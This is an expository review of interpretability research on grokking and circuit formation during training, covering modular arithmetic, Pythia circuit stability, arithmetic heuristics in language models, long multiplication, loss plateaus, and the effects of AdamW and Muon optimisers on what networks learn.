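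The accuracy curve reveals little about how a network reaches its answers. For a third network, He and colleagues added questions in which the reserved facts appeared only in second position. Its held-out accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but it did not reach its answers through a bridge that the logit lens decoded correctly. The logit lens could miss a bridge that the network represents in an unusual form. But this network also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which supports their view that it had learned a different mechanism.

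He and colleagues restrict their conclusions to transformers that share weights across layers, and they tried only a few ways of adding training questions.

### Different heads, same algorithm

Comparing an early circuit with a later one requires many checkpoints from a long run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released 154 checkpoints per model. The models trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks:

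- In indirect object identification, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary".
- In the pronoun task, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.
- In the greater-than task, it completes a range of years such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- In subject–verb agreement, it chooses "is" or "are".

For each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered, then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They measured performance as the average gap between the scores or probabilities of right and wrong continuations. A model can keep a large average gap and still get individual prompts wrong, so a stable score doesn't show that the model has mastered the task.

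They found little sign of a long hidden phase. Name-mover heads, the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the names task. Modular addition can give a similar result. When Nanda and colleagues gave networks fresh examples at every step instead of a small fixed training set, training and held-out loss fell together.

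Tigges and colleagues also state that circuits found at early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are "generally not meaningful". This follows at least partly from how they searched, so it doesn't settle whether interpretability needs a trained model. If a model barely prefers "Mary" to "John", many unrelated sets of connections might pass the test by recovering 80% of that small preference by chance. Nanda and colleagues could study earlier checkpoints because they were testing for one specified mechanism and could measure it separately from the network's overall performance.

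After the circuits formed, their parts kept changing. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, a head in another layer replaced the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as days or numbers. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate when a component stops contributing, but they leave the mechanism for future work.

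To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, they reverse-engineered the names task at the end of training. The finished circuit has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that one name, here "John", has already appeared twice.
2. A second set of heads uses this to direct the name movers away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary", while other heads lower the score of "John".

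At each earlier checkpoint, they measured how much of the effect at each step of the circuit came from heads of the expected type. They identified these heads again at each checkpoint, so a replacement head counted if it did the same job. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the circuit's last step, and they did not shift dramatically in any of the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

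If a circuit is a particular subset of components, then these circuits changed but the algorithm stayed the same. An explanation that names individual heads may become inaccurate after more training, while one that describes what the heads do is more likely to stay accurate.

The evidence for this is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm persisted on the names task alone, using 70 prompts. On the other tasks, they compared only which components were in the circuit and how many there were, and the pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training. They also began measuring only once every type of head in the finished circuit had appeared, so the result is little evidence about whether a half-formed circuit works in the same way. The measure was also derived from the finished circuit, but this is less likely to hide a change,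 because the scores would drop if heads outside the described circuit took over the work.

### Extra parts that the early circuit needed

Nanda and colleagues describe cleanup as the removal of stored answers that the circuit doesn't need. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) also reports late pruning, but the parts that disappeared had been useful.

They studied a graph neural network rather than a transformer. Its input is a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and each point repeatedly updates a list of numbers using information from its neighbours. The network had two layers, each of which took the minimum over the incoming information. Its task was to find the shortest distance from a source to each nearby point the way the Bellman-Ford algorithm does. At each step, a point's estimated distance becomes the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the line to that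 neighbour. Suppose A is 5 from the source by the direct line, and B is 2 from the source and 1 from A. A's estimate is 5 after one step and 3, by way of B, after two. The network's two layers correspond to these two steps.

The researchers trained the network on a few graphs of up to 6 points and tested it on hundreds of graphs of up to 200. They added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that tends to push unneeded ones to zero. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that the smallest solution would use 10 parameters, and MINAR, their method for finding circuits, picked out those 10 from the trained network's 18,240 connections. The test error, which is the sum of the relative errors in the distances, averaged over graphs, was 0.0578 for the whole network, 0.0545 for the 10 connections alone, and more than 21,000 for the network without them.

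The whole network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes, almost as soon as its training loss had settled, so it didn't grok. But the 10 connections in the final circuit did not work by themselves until about pass 3,000. When the researchers searched the earlier checkpoints, they found a circuit that generalised by pass 1,000 but was much larger, and it shrank as training continued. In another version of the experiment, the smallest circuit did not appear until around pass 18,000.

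Running only the final connections in an earlier checkpoint is much like measuring restricted loss, but the two experiments gave opposite results. Late in circuit formation, the modular addition network did better when Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts that would survive, because the other parts interfered with the answer. The shortest-path network at pass 1,000 did worse with only its final connections, because the connections it later lost were still contributing to the answer. He, Jenne and colleagues draw a similar contrast with 2025 work by Li and colleagues on "vestigial circuits", which store training examples or follow rules of thumb that don't generalise, and which regularisation later removes.

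Judging an early checkpoint by the finished network's circuit can be misleading. At pass 1,000, the shortest-path network already handled graphs far larger than any it had trained on, using a mechanism with more parts than the final one. Someone who judged it by its final circuit would wrongly conclude that it had not yet learned the task. The researchers avoided this mistake by searching the checkpoint itself, which is the closest any of these studies came to analysing an early network independently of the finished one. But the network was already performing well by then, and they knew which algorithm to look for.

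He, Jenne and colleagues call the extra parameters a necessary part of the early circuit, which slightly overstates their evidence. They showed that the final 10 connections were not enough at that stage and that a larger set was enough, but some of the larger set could still have been redundant.

Their result also doesn't overturn the account of cleanup in modular addition, because they built a network whose structure resembles the algorithm it learns and used a different penalty on the weights. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty on modular addition, none of their networks grokked. Researchers have to test case by case whether the surplus parts of a partly trained network help or interfere, by removing them and checking whether the network's answers on held-out data get better or worse.

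## What does a model compute when it stops short of the rule?

Most of those networks went on to learn their tasks. Others settle at an intermediate accuracy, and it is hard to tell from the score alone what they have learned. A network may have a working circuit for the rule alongside stored answers that sometimes outweigh it. It may follow a different procedure that often gives the right answer. Or it may carry out most of the rule but lack a step. Researchers have studied networks of all three kinds with scores between 81% and 84%, although they measured accuracy in different ways.

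### When rule and memory are evenly matched

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) build a theory on the idea that weight decay favours the rotation circuit over stored answers. The theory also predicts when the rule should fail to replace those answers. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Once a network fits its training data, larger logits make its answers more confident and lower the loss further, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so training strengthens it and weakens less efficient ones.

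Varma and colleagues expected the memorising and generalising circuits to be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, because only the memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows. Training should favour the generalising circuit above that size and the memorising circuit below it. The critical size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which penalises both circuits in the same way.

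They tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To measure the rule alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the cosine pattern that the rotation circuit produces. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, but the rule-following networks did not.

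The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on only some of them. When they kept enough pairs, the networks still answered the removed ones correctly. Below a threshold, accuracy on the removed pairs dropped sharply, often to nearly zero, even though the networks still got every remaining pair right. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

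If the networks had only memorized all the answers, weight decay would have eroded the answers to the removed pairs even when many pairs remained. The high scores above the threshold are therefore good evidence that the networks had learned the rule. Below the threshold, an explanation that was accurate before the second round of training would no longer describe the network afterwards.

Near the critical size, the theory allows either one circuit to take over or the network to keep both and reach only a middling held-out accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking. To look for it, they trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training. In one example, held-out accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but only to 83%, which at these dataset sizes means between 1,800 and 1,950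 wrong answers.

These networks may not have finished learning. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalised fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% for ten million passes and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had produced a more efficient circuit for the rule, and they guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have reached 100% with more training.

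To estimate how much each circuit contributed, they attributed the part of the logits that matched the cosine pattern, at any of the 56 possible frequencies, to the rule and the rest to memorization. In the ungrokking experiments, the ratio of the rule's contribution to memorization's grew by six orders of magnitude as the training set got larger, and held-out accuracy rose with it.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this method overestimates the rule's contribution, because stored answers partly match the cosine pattern. In a calculation for an idealised lookup table of 1,500 pairs, which contains no rule, the method attributes about 12% of the table's score for each right answer to the rule. But the overestimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored pairs, which varied only about fourfold in those experiments, so it can't explain a change of six orders of magnitude.

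The researchers needed to know the rule to make this split, because the rule determines which pattern to look for. They had no independent description of memorisation and treated it as whatever was left over. The method also divides the network's output rather than its components, so it doesn't show which weights belong to which circuit.

Critical dataset size is less definite than the theory suggests. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached 70% held-out accuracy, while ungrokked networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept is oversimplified, because a network's starting point and training history affect which circuits it learns. Their explanation also relies on weight decay, although other researchers have observed grokking without it.

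### Removing the memorised answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, identified the individual neurons that hold the rule and the stored answers. They trained an MLP with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. To force the network to memorise, they replaced the labels of 35% of the training pairs with random numbers. No rule produces those labels, about 1,650 in all, so the network can reproduce them only by storing them.

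Without weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the held-out pairs and its training labels, including the wrong ones. It therefore gave the wrong modular sum for about 17% of all pairs, and almost all of these errors matched the wrong labels in its training data. The semi-grokked networks, by contrast, got every training pair right and made all their errors on held-out pairs.

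Neurons that help compute modular addition have periodic weights, while neurons that store individual answers need not. Doshi and colleagues broke each neuron's weights down into frequency components and scored how concentrated the weights were in a few of them. The score is the sum of the components' fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if only one component is nonzero and 1/n if n components are equally strong and the rest are zero. In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong labels, the neurons formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low.

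The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the least periodic neurons first made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong labels, but accuracy stayed high on the held-out pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs. Removing the most periodic first lowered accuracy on both of these groups, while the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. The less periodic neurons had therefore mainly stored the wrong labels, and the network relied on the rule for training pairs that fitted it.

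Removing each group of neurons impaired the behaviour attributed to it, which is stronger evidence of two separable mechanisms than a split of the logits. Doshi and colleagues didn't need a network trained on clean data for comparison, but they had to know that solutions to modular addition are periodic. A score designed for that task may not separate rule from memory in another. They report the removal experiments for the MLP. For one-layer transformers, they show that stronger weight decay produces more periodic neurons and less memorisation.

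With strong enough weight decay, the MLP first learned the whole training set, including the wrong labels, and then unlearned the wrong labels. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65% while held-out accuracy stayed near 100%, and it now gave the true sum for most mislabelled pairs. The network had learned the rule, though its training accuracy alone might suggest that it had stopped well short of its task.

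### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text rather than from a complete table of sums, and their errors don't necessarily come from stored answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and every number and answer was a single token. The models' accuracy varied widely.

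| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The smaller models are worse at division than their scores suggest, because the task requires only the whole-number part of the quotient and half of the answers are 0.

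The researchers found the circuit by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the later layers produce the answer. The model needed only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, roughly 1.5%, to perform well.

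Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number left a particular remainder, matched a pattern of digits, or equalled the other number in the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics, and argue that the model answers by adding up the contributions of many of them. For 226 − 68, suppose that some neurons raise the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, some raise those of numbers ending in 8, and some raise those of numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the most support even though no single neuron identifies it as the answer.

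An automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. A neuron qualified if the heuristic applied to at least 60% of the prompts the neuron contributed to most strongly. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. The model still answered many of these prompts correctly, as one would expect if several heuristics support each answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not.

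The results were similar in all four models, so a model doesn't have to be good at arithmetic for this method to find structure in it. But the search for each circuit used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. For subtraction in Pythia-6.9B, the circuit therefore comes from the 4% of prompts that the model gets right. It may explain those correct answers without describing what the model does on the other 96%.

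Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, although they had suspected that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. On those prompts, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they raised the answer's logit too little. This difference in average support is modest, and it doesn't explain why the model preferred the particular wrong answer it gave.

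The heuristics do not appear to be left over from an earlier mechanism. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to 143,000, the neurons for the final heuristics appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly. The researchers began at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so they can't rule out a different mechanism before then.

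One study concludes that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. However, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that three mid-sized models do use a recognisable algorithm. The researchers found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that repeats periodically while moving steadily in one direction. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into one for the sum, using a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition. Interventions on the models supported this account, and the researchers could also describe the activity of individual neurons in terms of the helix.

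The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 8 is a heuristic in one account, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, as a periodic component of a helix would. The accounts differ on whether such neurons together carry out a single calculation. If they do, a wrong answer could come from adding inaccurately rather than from following a different rule. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that periodic features were only part of the mechanism, so the evidence doesn't yet show which description is better.

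Neither account required comparison with a perfectly accurate model, but both relied on the researchers' knowledge of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues needed the correct results to select their prompts and to define heuristics such as "the result is between 150 and 180". They chose the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and they note that categories chosen by people may miss abstractions the model uses.

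### Multiplication without the running sum

For long multiplication, researchers could compare a network that fails with one of the same size that succeeds. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the product starting with the units digit.

Ordinary training used only the questions and their answers. The successful network also trained at first on written intermediate steps. In this method, called implicit chain of thought, the researchers removed some of the steps after each pass through the data until the network had to produce the product directly. The successful network then got all 1,000 test products right, while the ordinarily trained network got less than 1% right. The failing network still got about 81% of individual digits right,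 but one wrong digit makes a product wrong.

The difficulty comes from carrying. The digits of the two factors are aᵢ and bⱼ, numbered from the right starting at 0. We can work out digit k of the product as follows.

1. Add up every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k.
2. Add the carry from the previous column, which gives the running sum.
3. Write the last digit of the running sum and carry the rest to the next column.

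For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the units digit depends on one product of digits, the thousands digit on ten, and the millions digit on all sixteen.

The failing network learned the units, tens and leading digits quickly and the hundreds digit later. Its loss on the four digits in between stopped improving, and training for 60 passes instead of 13 didn't change its accuracy. Bai and colleagues say the network never learned these middle digits, which seems too strong. If the 81% accuracy is an average over the eight digits of the product, and the other four are always right, the middle four must be right about 62% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Unless the average includes easier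 symbols, the network had learned something about the middle digits that the analysis doesn't explain.

To find out what the failing network lacked, the researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the product. Each product digit in the successful network responded to the digits it should depend on, but the middle digits in the failing network did not respond properly to the earlier digits of the factors. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal state. The probes recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

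They also worked out how the successful network collects the products it needs. Heads in its first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at various positions in the sequence. Heads in the second layer later retrieve that information for the column being calculated.

The running sum comes from the known rule, so an analyst could have looked for it in the failing network without a successful one. But a probe can fail either because the network lacks the running sum or because the probe was applied in the wrong place. Finding the running sum in a comparable network that succeeded showed that the probe could work. That network also showed that two layers are enough for the task, so the failing network's problem was how it had learned rather than its size.

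Bai and colleagues then trained a new two-layer network on questions and answers alone, but added a second objective that rewarded it for representing the running sum at each digit. It reached 99% accuracy. This is the best evidence that the missing running sum matters, but it does not show that nothing else was missing, because the added objective also gives the network information about carries that the answer's digits provide only indirectly. The new network's attention patterns were similar but not identical to those of the first successful network, so the two may multiply somewhat differently.

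Their conclusions about larger models need more care. They infer that scaling doesn't help because a 12-layer network also got about 1% of products right, but they cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95%. The missing step explains why the networks they studied failed, but it may not be an obstacle for every transformer.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires combining information from distant positions only because the numbers are written as a one-dimensional sequence. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters can do the task. The finding that the failing transformer lacked an accurate running sum still holds, because that transformer received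 a sequence. But the running sum is a step in one way of presenting and solving the problem, and an analyst who considered only that way could overlook a network that multiplied differently.

### Partial solutions that training later completes

A network can also lack a step temporarily. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers whose loss stays almost flat for a while and then drops suddenly. In their main task, the network is given 16 numbers and must copy the first, then write the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They generated new examples at every training step, so the network had no fixed set of answers to memorise.

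During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. A network that did only this and guessed the rest would get about 12% of its outputs right. It also tended to write the same number repeatedly. Networks trained on other tasks found different partial solutions:

- When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network predicted the final carry before it could produce the other digits.
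- When rearranging a sequence, it wrote the right symbols in the wrong order.
- When counting how often each symbol occurred, it repeated the same answer almost every time.

The missing step in the main task was attending to the right pair of numbers. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the positions each output needed rose during the plateau, while the loss barely changed. The network learned sooner when they multiplied the attention to those positions by ten from the start of training, and the plateau lasted longer when they reduced it.

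They also transplanted the attention and embedding weights from a finished network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from scratch. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they transplanted the finished MLP instead. These interventions show that learning where to attend was a major cause of the delay, and they are stronger evidence than the rise in attention alone. However, the transplanted weights had to come from a successful network, and the attention measure required the researchers to know which positions mattered.

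Gopalani and Hu also found repetition early in the training of large language models. In several Pythia models, the internal states that produced successive output tokens became nearly identical within a few training steps, and many outputs repeated one token. This suggests the repetitive stage isn't limited to small networks, but it doesn't show that the language models had learned the same kind of partial solution.

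The failing multiplication network also learned the digits at both ends of its answer before those in the middle, but its plateau did not end within 60 passes. A flat loss curve can't show whether such a network is stuck or learning slowly. Measuring its attention at successive checkpoints could help, because a shift towards the digits needed for each column would suggest that the network was still learning.

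## How do the optimiser and training schedule affect what there is to interpret?

Bai and colleagues compared two multiplication networks with the same design, but only one learned to multiply, because they were trained differently. In modular arithmetic, smaller differences in training can decide whether a network learns the rule. Nanda and colleagues found that a network may never learn it without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues found the same with too few training pairs. Model size, starting weights, the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training also matter, and some of these affect how a successful network computes its answers.

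### Model size and starting weights

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the pairs in a modular division task, with ten random starts for each size. The smallest models did badly on both training and held-out pairs. Somewhat larger ones learned both at about the same time, and only models larger than those grokked, learning the held-out pairs well after the training pairs.

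Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They measured how many passes a model needs to fit random labels, which it can only memorise, and how many it needs to reach 99% held-out accuracy on the real task. Larger models do both faster, but memorisation speeds up more steeply, so beyond a certain size it finishes first. They used the size at which the two times crossed to predict where consistent grokking would begin for each of ten primes. The predictions ranked the primes almost correctly, but typically overestimated the size by about 48%. Their averages exclude runs that never reached the required accuracy.

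Song and Ye also estimated that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, there are 6,328 training pairs and each label takes about 6.85 bits, so storing all the answers would need roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest models to score almost perfectly on both sets were slightly below that size. They were probably too small to store every training answer, so their accuracy is some evidence that they computed answers more compactly, though it doesn't show how. Song and Ye didn't examine circuits, so it's unknown whether models that generalise immediately contain fewer stored answers for an analyst to separate from the rule.

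Networks trained with identical settings don't all learn the rule. In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) trained 512 five-layer fully connected networks on addition modulo 113, each from different starting weights. Fourteen fitted every training pair but never exceeded 3% accuracy on the held-out pairs. A researcher who analysed one of those fourteen would learn little about the other 498.

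Lee studied how layers influence each other during training by changing one layer in a copy of a network, continuing to train both versions, and measuring how much the other layers diverged. Late in training, neighbouring layers responded most and distant ones least in 99.6% of the networks, including all fourteen that failed to learn the task. Orderly internal structure can therefore form in a network that hasn't learned its task, although the experiment measured influence between layers rather than a circuit.

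Another 512 networks were trained with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an optimiser that adds random noise to every step. Their training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 20% every few thousand steps and recovered within a few hundred. A checkpoint from one of these runs could have been saved in the middle of a drop.

### How AdamW and Muon change the weights

An optimiser uses gradients, which give the effect of each weight on the loss, to change the weights. AdamW, which Lee used for the first 512 networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate, so a weight whose gradient is steadily 0.001 moves about as far as one whose gradient is steadily 1. AdamW applies weight decay separately, multiplying every weight by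 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength, called a singular value. Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients for the matrix and sets all of that sum's singular values to 1 before using it as the update, a step called orthogonalisation. If the patterns in an update had strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, plain gradient descent would change the matrix a hundred times more along the strongest than along the weakest, while Muon would change it equally along all three.

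Calculating the patterns exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, normally repeated five times. The simplest version scales the strengths to below 1, then replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.9 becomes 0.99 after one iteration, but a strength of 0.1 becomes only 0.15, and reaches 0.66 after five. Muon's formula adds a fifth-power term. With too few iterations, weak patterns still count for less than strong ones.

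### Reaching 95% and staying there

Tveit and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, reported that networks grok in fewer passes through the training data with Muon than with AdamW. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 to find out which part of Muon is responsible, using 40% of the pairs for training. Wang counted a network as having grokked once it answered at least 95% of the held-out pairs correctly, which still allows about 280 wrong answers.

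For each run, Wang recorded the first step at which held-out accuracy reached the threshold (the first crossing) and the step after which accuracy never fell below the threshold again (the stable crossing). The table gives averages over five random starts. Muon also scales its updates according to the shape of each matrix, and two of the versions use only one of Muon's two components.

| Optimiser | First crossing | Stable crossing |
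|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 |

Orthogonalisation accounts for the improvement. Without it, Muon was no faster than AdamW and was much less consistent from run to run.

Which optimiser looks best can depend on whether we measure the first or the stable crossing of an accuracy threshold. In a comparison with eight random starts, Wang reduced Muon's Newton–Schulz iterations from five to one and dropped the scaling. This variant first crossed 95% accuracy after 1,395 steps on average, against 1,750 for full Muon. But in six of the eight runs, its accuracy later fell to between 23% and 38% before recovering, and its average stable crossing came at 3,800 steps, against 1,750 for full Muon.

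*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) contains a more extreme example from a single run on addition modulo 107. Its new variant of Muon reached 99% after 220 steps, about twenty times faster than ordinary Muon, which took 4,520. But the new variant later fell below 99% and was still below it at step 4,470. Almost all of the speed-up disappears if we count the steps until the variant returned to 99%.

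A researcher who stops training at the first crossing risks analysing a network that would lose accuracy with further training. Wang didn't examine circuits during the collapses, so we don't know whether the rotation circuit broke down or other parts of the network temporarily outweighed it.

A separate experiment with four random starts casts doubt on how stable full Muon is. At the learning rate used in the table, its average stable crossing came at 4,744 steps instead of 1,856. Wang doesn't explain the discrepancy, but these runs may have lasted longer, since they include stable crossings as late as step 7,769, whereas the main comparisons have none after 4,932. A crossing counts as stable if accuracy stays above the threshold until training ends, so a longer run gives accuracy more time to fall below it.

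The same experiment varied the learning rate.

| Learning rate | AdamW, first | AdamW, stable | Muon, first | Muon, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 | 7,633 | 5,481 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 6,044 | 1,856 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 7,769 | 881 | 6,631 |

With AdamW, a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the first crossing eight times earlier but did not make the stable crossing any earlier. At the lowest rate, one of the four AdamW runs never reached the threshold, so the averages for that rate exclude it.

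Muon's advantage also depended on the task. On subtraction modulo 97, full Muon needed 8,925 steps to reach 95% and did so in only four of five runs, while AdamW needed 5,850 and succeeded in every run. Wang attributes this to Muon's scaling and writes that the versions without it beat both full Muon and AdamW. The one-iteration version did, but the five-iteration version took 6,230 steps, more than AdamW.

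### Why AdamW can lose accuracy again

Tang, Chen and Liu (*Beyond Quadratic Loss*, 2026) studied sudden jumps in loss during AdamW training, which may be related to the drops in accuracy that Wang reported. They varied β₁ and β₂, which control how quickly AdamW's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, respectively, discount old values. Settings closer to 1 give older gradients more weight.

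Once a network fits its data well, its gradients become very small. AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so the steps get larger as that average gradually shrinks. Eventually a step overshoots the narrow region of low loss and the loss jumps. The large gradients that follow raise the average again, so the steps get smaller and the network recovers. The cycle can then repeat.

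Tang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on division modulo 53 and fitted the boundary between runs with and without these cycles as 1 − β₂ ≈ 2.21(1 − β₁)^0.92. At the usual β₁ of 0.9, the boundary is at a β₂ of about 0.73, and the cycles occur above it. AdamW's default β₂ is 0.999, so a researcher who keeps the default settings can expect repeated jumps on this task. Networks learning addition modulo 53 had a similar boundary.

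This could explain why Wang's AdamW networks kept falling below the threshold, but neither study tests the connection. Tang and colleagues measured loss rather than held-out accuracy and used only one random start per task.

### Different spectra after the same task

Wang also compared the embeddings that the optimisers produced. AdamW concentrated the embedding's strength in relatively few frequencies, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, while Muon left it spread almost evenly. Measured in the same way that Doshi and colleagues measured concentration in neurons, the embedding scored 0.085 with AdamW and 0.022 with Muon. There are 48 distinct frequencies modulo 97, so a perfectly even spread would score about 0.021. The scores are equivalent to about 12 equally strong frequencies for AdamW and about 45 for Muon.

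If Muon networks use most of the available frequencies, some existing methods would be less informative about them. Restricted loss, for example, keeps a few key frequencies and deletes the rest, which only makes sense if the network relies mainly on a few frequencies. But a network with an even spectrum can still contain a circuit. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*'s analysis of modular multiplication, activity that seemed to cover every frequency became sparse after the numbers were relabelled.

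The score is also coarse, as Wang acknowledges, because it averages over the whole embedding. If each of the embedding's 128 dimensions followed one clean wave, with all 48 frequencies represented about equally, the average would be as even as that of a random embedding, although the two would need completely different explanations.

Wang considered whether Muon's embedding looks random because training had hardly changed it. Every version in the study trained the embedding with AdamW, so Muon could affect it only through the other layers. For both optimisers, the difference between the final and initial embeddings was about 99% of the initial embedding's size, and Wang concludes that Muon reached a different solution. However, shrinking a random embedding to almost nothing would also change it by nearly 100% and would leave its spectrum even. With Nanda and colleagues' weight decay, 5,000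 steps of shrinking alone would change it by 99.3%. Wang's comparison therefore shows that the embedding changed, but not that it acquired a new structure.

Ablating frequencies in the trained Muon network could show whether it uses many of them, a few that are obscured by averaging, or none in particular. So far, the evidence of a different solution comes from one author's experiments on one small architecture and one family of tasks.

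### Learning cases together or separately

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that Muon's equal treatment of patterns has a drawback. They compared Muon mainly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient without rescaling it. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then adds weaker ones. This is a simplicity bias, because the network learns simple solutions before complicated ones. A simplified form of Muon instead learns all the patterns at once.

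To test what this means for transformers, they trained two-layer models to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers. Starting at 1, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 but never −2. The model trained with SGD continued sequences with a skip of −2 nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly on the −2 sequences. The SGD model also relied more on one attention head than the other, whereas the Muon model used both more equally.

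The difference is clearer in a simpler experiment, where a linear network had to convert four numbers between seven input formats and seven output formats. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and simplified Muon both learned these perfectly, but only the SGD network was correct on the others. Its hidden layer had approximately four active dimensions, the number the task requires, while the Muon network's had more. An analyst who explained one combination in the SGD network could expect the explanation to hold for the rest, but might need a separate explanation for each combination in the Muon network.

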